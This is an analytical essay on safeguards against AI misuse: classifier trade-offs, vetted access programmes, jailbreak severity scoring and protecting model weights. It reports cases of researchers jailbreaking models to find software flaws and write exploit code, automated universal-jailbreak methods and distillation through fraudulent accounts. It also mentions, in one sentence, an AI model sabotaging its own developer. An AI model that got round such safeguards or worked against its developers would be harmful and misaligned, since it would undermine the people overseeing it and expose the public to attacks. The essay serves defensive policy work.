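The formula makes a developer's safeguards look better than they are when its model can do the harm in a single session, because one jailbreak is enough and the fix comes too late. Like the uplift model, it treats every attacker as working alone, although people share jailbreaks. Also, w includes the time before the developer learns that a jailbreak exists, which may be long if the attacker is careful. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers must give outside researchers effective channels for reporting what they find. Anthropic opened one for Fable 5 in the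 summer of 2026 and announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Capability helps both sides

A more capable model is better at working out what a request is really for, so it is harder to mislead. But attackers can also use capable models to search for jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) found that automated attacks succeed more often when the attacking model is more capable, and less often the more the target's capability exceeds the attacker's.

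If that holds, the developer of the leading model has an advantage, since its attackers have to work with weaker tools. The advantage mostly applies to refusals, because a classifier has to screen every request with little compute and is therefore a smaller model. Improving only the main model makes it harder to mislead but leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before.

Developers can also run automated attacks on their own models before others do. According to Forkast, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

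The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. The 40-fold rise came with a newer model, but the comparison can't separate the effect of that model's abilities from the effect of any extra work its developer put into classifiers. The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come from a different domain. Until somebody runs the same test on a series of models, an analyst should measure how long new attacks take on each new model.

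### The limit set by false alarms

How many legitimate users a stricter classifier turns away depends on how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject.

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer blocks everything above a threshold t. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve with its mean at s. Then

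misses = Φ(t − s)

false alarms = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. With s at 4, a threshold of 1.67 misses 1 per cent of harmful requests and blocks 4.7 per cent of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.91 cuts the misses to 0.1 per cent and raises false alarms to 18 per cent. At 0.28, the classifier misses only 0.01 per cent but blocks 39 per cent of harmless requests. The table adds a subject where the two curves lie closer together and one where they lie further apart.

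| Harmful requests missed | False alarms, curves 3 apart | False alarms, curves 4 apart | False alarms, curves 5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 18% | 2.8% |
| 0.01% | 76% | 39% | 10% |

Cybersecurity probably resembles the column for 3 more than biological weapons do, because attack and defence look so alike. The curves are invented, and real ones will be less regular, but any two overlapping curves force the same kind of trade-off.

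Once the developer sets a maximum false-alarm rate, it can calculate the capability level at which the classifier stops being adequate. Suppose the risk standard allows 1 per cent of harmful requests through for today's model, and each new version doubles the harm a leaked answer can do. This permitted miss rate then halves with every version, to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 per cent. If the developer will block at most 20 per cent of harmless requests, and the score curves for harmful and harmless requests are 4 standard deviations apart, the miss rate can't go below 0.08 per cent. The classifier is therefore adequate for three more versions and fails at the fourth, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

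False alarms also make it harder for people to review what the classifier flags. Out of a million requests about virology, perhaps 100 are harmful. With a false positive rate of 18 per cent, the classifier flags about 180,000 harmless requests along with those 100, and no team can read them all to decide whom to ban.

The miss rates above hold only for people who make no effort to hide what they want. A jailbreak in effect lowers a request's score. If an attacker lowers it by 2 standard deviations, the miss rate at the first threshold rises from 1 per cent to 37 per cent. To bring the miss rate back to 1 per cent, the developer would have to block 63 per cent of harmless requests.

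Better training helps more than any choice of threshold because it widens the gap between the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests. If the average scores are 5 standard deviations apart instead of 4, the classifier can miss a tenth as many harmful requests and still block fewer harmless ones. A developer can also make each false alarm less disruptive for the user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 by passing blocked requests to an older model.

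### Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

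Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block;
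- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professional testers also do every day and which the classifiers should block for now;
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, many of which they should allow, though they block a large share as part of the margin;
- benign uses, such as debugging, which they block only by mistake.

Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow it to find the rest, because defenders need to find flaws too. What should be blocked therefore changes whenever a competitor releases a model that is better at finding flaws.

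On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

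Anthropic argued in its defence that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It added that thousands of hours of testing before launch had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

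By Anthropic's account, the government's letter cited national security authorities without giving details of the concern, and officials described the evidence only verbally. There is a reasonable case for the suspension. Three days after launch, nobody could be sure how far the technique would reach, and the model behind the classifiers was, by its developer's own description, exceptionally good at breaking into systems. If the gap turned out to be wide, a short suspension would have been a minor burden by comparison. But researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

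Outside commentators disagreed about who had overreached. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accepts that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, though it admits knowing very little about the specifics, and considers the government's response disproportionate. It is also wary of Anthropic's wish to set rules for the industry. AI Frontiers, by contrast, considers even narrow jailbreaks dangerous when they concern a high-risk subject. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Forkast points to unequal treatment, since GPT-5.6 had similar weaknesses but went on sale the following month.

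Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could also produce the results in Amazon's report. Whether the safeguard is adequate depends on what the technique would have gotten Fable 5 to do on a harder target, where weaker models fail, and the comparison doesn't show that. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it describes tests only on weaker models. A better test would have been to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do.

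The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and users had already complained about the first version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will block new ones.

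Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests had identified the same flaws. So the repair probably did little to reduce access to that kind of help, and it moved the classifier closer to the point where it raises too many false alarms to be worth using. Anthropic accepted this to meet a standard that others had set and that it considered mistaken. Someone estimating a capability limit by Anthropic's standard alone would have judged the original classifier adequate, even though the model was unavailable for nineteen days.

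### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the dispute was that there was no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Software security has long had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for grading vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a counterpart for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published a fuller draft soon after Fable 5 returned. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware called the two strikingly similar in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the second.

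Both grade a jailbreak on the same four questions, and both cover cyberattacks only.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take the attacker beyond existing tools? | 4 for expert-level output with severe consequences; 0 ends the scoring | 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards; 0 if existing tools do as well |
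| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack; 0 for one action or target |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | Higher when the user needs less skill and effort | 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort; 0 if experts have to steer it |
| How easily can someone obtain it? | Full score if it is public; 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | 3 if anyone can look it up; 0 if it takes huge computing costs, privileged access or special infrastructure |

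In Anthropic's draft, the sum of the four scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Risk depends on the product of such factors, but adding the scores still works if each point stands for a fixed multiple of risk. Adding points then amounts to multiplying risks, and a steep scale of levels is the right choice. Staff may raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it. The Forum groups the first two questions under severity and the last two under likelihood, and the first question sets both a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating.

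That first question makes the score, in effect, a measure of marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have scored high. A model that finds it today scores 0, because every scanner detects it. The jailbreak and the model's behaviour are the same in both cases, but the available alternatives have changed.

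This kind of score is sensible for triage, since staff should first repair the gaps that give attackers something new. It is not enough on its own for setting a capability limit. By the Forum's definition, a capability gain score of 3 means that the safeguard has failed almost completely, but the resulting harm depends on how capable the model is without the safeguard. An analyst would also need the unsafeguarded model's results on the same tasks and the date of the comparison.

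By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would probably have scored CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Anthropic drew up the scale within weeks of the dispute, which doesn't make it wrong, but a government that had just shut down a model would want somebody else to do the scoring. The Forum is taking comments on its version of the scale until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

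## Access controls

Access controls let a developer use what it knows about the person asking, whereas a classifier must infer intent from the wording of the request. If a hospital's security team and an anonymous account send the same question about a software flaw, the developer can answer the hospital's team in full and refuse the anonymous account. The developer can then keep a strict classifier for the public without turning away the professionals most affected by its false alarms.

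The simplest access control is an identity check. OpenAI asks individuals who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work for a government ID and runs a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, and those who don't drop back to ordinary access. The ID makes it harder to sign up under a false name and the passkey makes it harder to take over someone else's account, but neither shows what the person intends to do.

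In a vetted-user programme, the developer reviews what an organisation does, why it needs the model and how well it protects its own systems. It may then offer approved organisations a separate version, either by loosening the filters around the same model or by training a variant that refuses less. It can also delay wider release to give defenders some months to prepare.

In August 2026, Anthropic added another form of access, in which customers get the model's results without being able to talk to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a company can have the model scan its code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but cannot ask it to write an attack. This removes a lot of the risk, but probably not all of it, because much of the world runs on open-source code that anybody can copy. Unless Anthropic checks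 who is responsible for the code, a customer could scan software that thousands of other organisations use and keep the list of flaws.

### The programmes of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company's reason, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, was that the model had near-unrivalled hacking skill. Anthropic later claimed the same skill for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the announcement as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had an interest in describing its model as formidable, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development, which means turning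 a known flaw into an attack.

Anthropic calls this restricted release Project Glasswing. Its partners were eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises them up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet security requirements first, and for most partners a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

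Anthropic also said in that announcement, on 2 June, that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 publicly and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. The earlier post had said that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, which most likely explains the difference between the two statements. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers strong by giving up precision, and gave a different version of the model to the people who most needed precise classifiers.

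Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that over 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the classifiers, and that the two versions performed effectively the same in those sessions. For biology, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a third version, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber ones kept. One of the findings behind this caution concerned adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes in gene therapy. Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, though nobody had trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

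Apart from the suspension in June, Anthropic has kept this arrangement and widened it. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. The security programme also covers Claude Opus 5.5, which belongs to the class below Mythos. It has to, because the benchmark results on the same page show that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6 per cent on a test of cyberattack scenarios, compared with 61.7 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.1. A capability that Anthropic had reserved for its top class had reached the next class down, so more models need access controls even if the company's standard for what is dangerous stays the same.

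In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its own capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, suspicious requests from ordinary users went to the weaker GPT-5.2 by default. People who proved their identity faced fewer restrictions, and researchers who needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the reason for these controls with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the code or someone planning to attack it.

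In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less and can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI also gave it to the British and American government institutes for testing. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it expected versions of its current safeguards to suffice for its upcoming, more powerful general models, but not for models it had deliberately made more permissive. It expected later models to need more expansive defences, but did not say at what capability level.

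By August the programme had a new name, Daybreak, and two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red provides models trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0 per cent. For requests like these, then, a thief with a Blue account is hardly better off than a member of the public, and a thief with a Red account gets nearly everything. (The figures count answers and don't show whether the answers were any good.)

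GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed in its Critical tier, got a perfect score on a benchmark for developing exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI decided to make Astra generally available but to give its advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later to Daybreak Blue members.

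Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the companies now have a say in who can defend themselves well. OpenAI wrote in April that it thought deciding this centrally was neither practical nor appropriate, so it automated the checks and sought to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need the most advanced tools. Both companies therefore have good reasons to admit more people, but each person they admit weakens the control a little.

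### More users, more leaks

An access control fails if one approved user sells their access, loses their password or lied on the application. Let p be the chance that this happens to a given account in a year, and N the number of accounts. If accounts leak independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak in the year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Accounts | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
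|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Project Glasswing had about 200 partners after its expansion, but each partner is an organisation where dozens of staff may use the model. OpenAI's programme includes thousands of individuals, so it belongs near the bottom of the table. Unless OpenAI's checks are extraordinarily good, it should assume that somebody on the list is not what they claim to be. This is a strong argument for tiers like Blue and Red, which let the developer keep the list short where a leak would do the most damage.

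The real value of p is unknown. VKTR, a trade site, refers to a report that an unauthorised group got into Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch. If that is right, 0.1 per cent a year is probably too low. Leaks are also unlikely to be independent, because one phishing campaign can catch ten people at the same company. For the same p, that makes both years without leaks and years with many leaks more likely.

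A developer that tolerates a 10 per cent yearly chance of a leak can have 105 accounts if p, the yearly chance of a leak from any one account, is 0.1 per cent. Cutting p to 0.01 per cent raises the limit roughly in proportion, to 1,053. But p is likely to rise with capability, because a stronger model is worth more to a thief. If p doubles with each capability step, the limit falls from 105 accounts to 52 after one step and 13 after three. By then the list may be too short to include the defenders it was meant for, which would make the control inadequate in the same way as a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests.

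A leaked account does less damage than stolen weights because the developer can close it, so it matters how much time the attacker needs. The invented project from the earlier sections takes 80 months without AI, and each step of capability halves that time, so someone using a leaked account at step 3 needs 10 months. If the developer always notices within a month, nobody can finish the project on one stolen account until step 6.3. If noticing takes three months, the limit falls to step 4.7. An attacker who moves from one stolen account to another can finish at a lower step.

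Detecting misuse depends on keeping records, but Anthropic's 30-day retention rule has an exception. Eligible security customers with an existing zero-retention agreement may keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a monitoring system that runs on their own servers is ready. These customers have sound reasons for secrecy, but they are also among the few who can use the model with reduced safeguards, and an intruder in one of their accounts would leave less evidence for Anthropic to find.

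### Copying through outputs

A competitor can acquire part of a model's ability without an unrestricted account by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers legitimately use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and Fortune (2026) reported it as an allegation. By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged about 670 exchanges. A busy programmer might reach that number in a few weeks, so individual accounts would not necessarily have looked unusual. The case is also relevant to identity checks, because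 Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China and thousands of accounts got past that restriction.

Anthropic added a classifier for distillation in Fable 5 because it was concerned that a copy of the model's abilities could reach the market without any of its safeguards.

An access control should still slow this kind of copying, since nobody can train on answers they can't get. If only a few hundred organisations can make a model write exploits, only they get examples to train on. But restricting who can get exploits doesn't stop competitors from copying general programming ability. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's cyber skill as a direct result of its ability to understand and change complex software, and every paying customer can use that ability in Fable 5. A competitor that copied it would presumably get some of the hacking skill too.

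The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be part of the explanation. The gap would be consistent with Moonshot having copied general ability from a model whose dangerous capabilities were withheld. But one model from one company is weak evidence for this, and Moonshot may have focused on other capabilities.

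### When open models catch up

Access controls stop working once an open-weight model can do the same things as the developer's model, even if the developer vets its users perfectly and none of its outputs leak. This can happen without any change to the developer's model.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, drawing on outside data, put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* of July 2026 measured the gap for cyberattacks more directly. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A month before, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had put the gap at five to seven months, according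 to Figueiredo (2026) in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. The Decoder reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

These figures come from separate tasks and simulated networks, and from two open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of those models, so the real gap may be a little smaller. But a later joint test of Kimi K3 found that it trailed closed models by a wide margin, even though it had beaten GLM-5.2 and set a new record for open models. K3 answered requests for exploits without resistance, so refusals don't explain the margin. Converting the margin from benchmark points into months would require knowing when the closed models passed K3's score.

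Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. Until 2026, anyone with an account could query the best closed models, study their answers and copy the models. Mythos Preview was the first to be released only to selected partners because of its cyber skills. If that makes copying slower, the lag for its abilities should be longer than four to seven months. In June, Anthropic still expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards.

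The capability limit of an access control therefore depends on the open models. In the invented example, a model with no safeguard breaks the risk standard at step 1.95. If the best open model is at step 1.5 and the developer's restricted model is at step 3, the restriction works, because it keeps the public from having a model well past the limit. Once an open model passes step 1.95, total risk is above the standard whatever the developer does with its own model, though restricting the step 3 model still prevents some additional harm.

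A marginal standard would hide the total risk of misuse, because a developer's own model adds less risk as open models improve. Governments have to deal with attacks no matter whose model made them possible, so an absolute standard is more useful to them.

An access control therefore delays misuse by roughly the length of the lag, and the delay helps only if somebody uses that time.

### What to do with the time

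In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper, and within a couple of years a job that needed a huge computing cluster may run on a good gaming chip. To restrict only the most advanced systems, a government can watch a handful of companies. But misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. To keep that level out of reach permanently, the government would have to watch more and more people as the cost fell, with less and less success.

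She concludes that an indefinite ban on the spread of such models would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. She wants governments instead to lengthen the buffer with limited delays and better forecasts, and to use the time to build defences. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and building new models into defensive software before attackers have them. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, investing in vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these suggestions as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

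*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* provides a more systematic way to look for such measures. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to harm into five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. All the safeguards covered so far act at the first two stages. Adaptation acts at the other three:

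- avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for example by punishing it or by keeping necessary materials from the attacker;
- defence accepts that someone will try and makes the attempt less likely to succeed;
- remedy accepts that some attempts will succeed and limits the damage.

For a cyberattack on infrastructure, they suggest better detection and international justice agreements as avoidance, AI-assisted defence and information-sharing as defence, and spare capacity, repair plans and compensation as remedy. They compare the division to climate policy, where a government can cut emissions or prepare for the warming that happens anyway. They want more adaptation for much the same reason as Toner, which is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to match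 it for a tenth of that.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion post for general readers, uses road traffic as its example. It notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of cars kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The example is encouraging, but cars had been killing people for more than half a century by then, whereas open models lag closed ones by about half a year.

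In the invented example, adaptation raises the limit of 1.95 steps. If better defences foil nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the limit rises to 2.53. If screening of materials adds six months of work that no AI model can shorten, it rises to 2.44. A developer would gain the same increase from a safeguard that takes six months to evade, but a user of an open model can't switch off the screening. With both measures the limit is 3.36, and with 21 months of unavoidable extra work there is no limit.

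Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a trial of the idea. Within about two months, its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. To fix 10,000 flaws within the four to seven months that AISI measured, maintainers would have to fix about 1,400 to 2,500 a month, while the models kept finding more. Users then have to install the fixes, and some hospitals and water companies are slow to do so. Toner anticipated that the buffer might be too short or the changes too difficult, and says that if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive at once, she wouldn't like our chances.

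It is also unclear who is responsible for all this. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha observes that developers' policies concentrate on preventing misuse and say little about responding to it, and that existing adaptation frameworks don't settle how they would be carried out. He blames incentives, since the firm that builds resilience pays for it while all of society benefits. He proposes a public register where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance for what they would do if a given event occurred. For example, a utility could file its plan for when an open model reaches the level of Mythos Preview. At present, a developer can hold back a model for half a year while a utility makes no preparations.

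### Where defence is slow

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to permanently keep catastrophically dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and building in technical safeguards. Their case is strongest in biology, where defenses take much longer to deploy than in software. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of machines overnight. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took most of a year, and getting them to everyone took much longer.

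If a defence takes d months to build and an access restriction lasts b months, society is exposed for d − b months, or not at all if b is larger. For a flaw that takes 3 months to fix, a 6-month restriction is enough, and extending it has no benefit. In biology, where a defence such as a broad vaccine and the factories to make it can take 60 months, a 6-month restriction leaves 54 months of exposure, and each further month of restriction removes one.

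Hundreds of thousands of organisations may need help finding software flaws, but far fewer people have a legitimate need for detailed advice on making viruses more dangerous. Developers can therefore give fewer users access to that advice, which makes leaks less likely. Open models may also lag further behind in biology if their developers leave dangerous virology out of the training data, which AISI's early results suggest can work. Hacking skill is harder to leave out because it builds on ordinary programming. All of this depends on open developers cooperating, and a single developer that doesn't is enough to end the restriction.

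None of this refutes Toner, who supports limited delays and objects only to planning on permanent ones. Her worry about freedom also applies to biology, where Bernardi and colleagues point out that restricting a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and the scientists who fight diseases. Anthropic's classifiers at first sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, including many that posed little risk. But the calculations suggest treating the two fields differently. In cybersecurity, a developer can reasonably plan to widen access within months, about as fast as defenders can repair their systems. In biology, it should widen access much more slowly, and governments should start the five-year projects now, while the models that would make them urgent are still hard to get.

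## Protecting the model's weights

Stealing a model's weights defeats its refusal training, classifiers and access controls. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led the think tank RAND's research on weight security, says that almost nothing then stops the thief from abusing the model. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which Nevo puts at an estimated $78 million for GPT-4, while running a finished model usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens.

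In the uplift model, anyone who gets a copy of stolen weights can evade the safeguards with almost no effort. The hypothetical safeguard that took 15 months to evade had a capability limit of 3.81 steps, but against people with the weights the limit is 1.95, the same as with no safeguard.

A developer can close a stolen account or retrain a classifier, but it can't recall stolen weights, which stay just as dangerous after it releases a better model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. A stolen copy stops mattering only when society has built defences against what the model can do, or when open-weight models can do the same.

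### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

Most of today's vocabulary comes from that RAND report. Nevo and his co-authors interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and described the security that should stop each class. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, lists each class's resources.

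| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Budget and time for one operation | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000, several days | Usually one person |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000, several weeks | One person or a small group |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months | About 10 |
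| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, about a year | About 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years | About 1,000 |

Leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo describe SL3 as broadly secure against everyone except states, and SL5 as what a company would need against China.

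RAND defines its levels with words such as "likely" and "most", but an estimate of risk needs a probability. Dean instead places a company at a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights within two months. If such attackers made six attempts in a year, one after another, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^6, or 26 per cent. Two companies at the same level can therefore face very different risks, depending on how many attackers try to steal their weights.

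The requirements for the highest security levels are also the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 varied widely. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, has since extended the scheme. In March 2026 it published a first draft of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on the measures that take years to prepare. It also widens the aim beyond preventing theft to preventing sabotage as well, including sabotage by an AI model that works against its own developer.

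RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July, applies the five levels to the techniques behind a model. Those techniques are much harder to protect than weights, because an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A rival who learns them still needs the computers and data to train a model, so losing them causes harm more slowly than losing the weights. Even good protection of the weights does not stop the techniques from leaking.

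### Types of defence

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or dictate them to someone else. Defenders can therefore focus on keeping a large file in a few places. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, some researchers at AI companies still keep weights on their own machines, though the speaker expects this to become rarer.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who can read the weights. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who is 98 per cent sure that each employee is trustworthy. If 50 employees can read the weights, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 37 per cent. With 10 employees it is 82 per cent. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. This disagreement matters less because a company can let many people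 use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. RAND includes such interfaces from SL3 upwards.

A cap on how fast data can leave the protected system works even when other defences have failed. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 2-terabyte file takes about 231 days to get out, and at 10 kilobytes a second it takes over six years. The cap protects smaller models less well. If developers learn to fit the same capability into a tenth of the space, 231 days becomes 23, and the developer has to lower the cap to keep the same protection. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether caps are compatible with normal work. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on data leaving the systems that hold the weights, with larger transfers made on encrypted storage devices, and they concede that this could rule out training one model across several sites.

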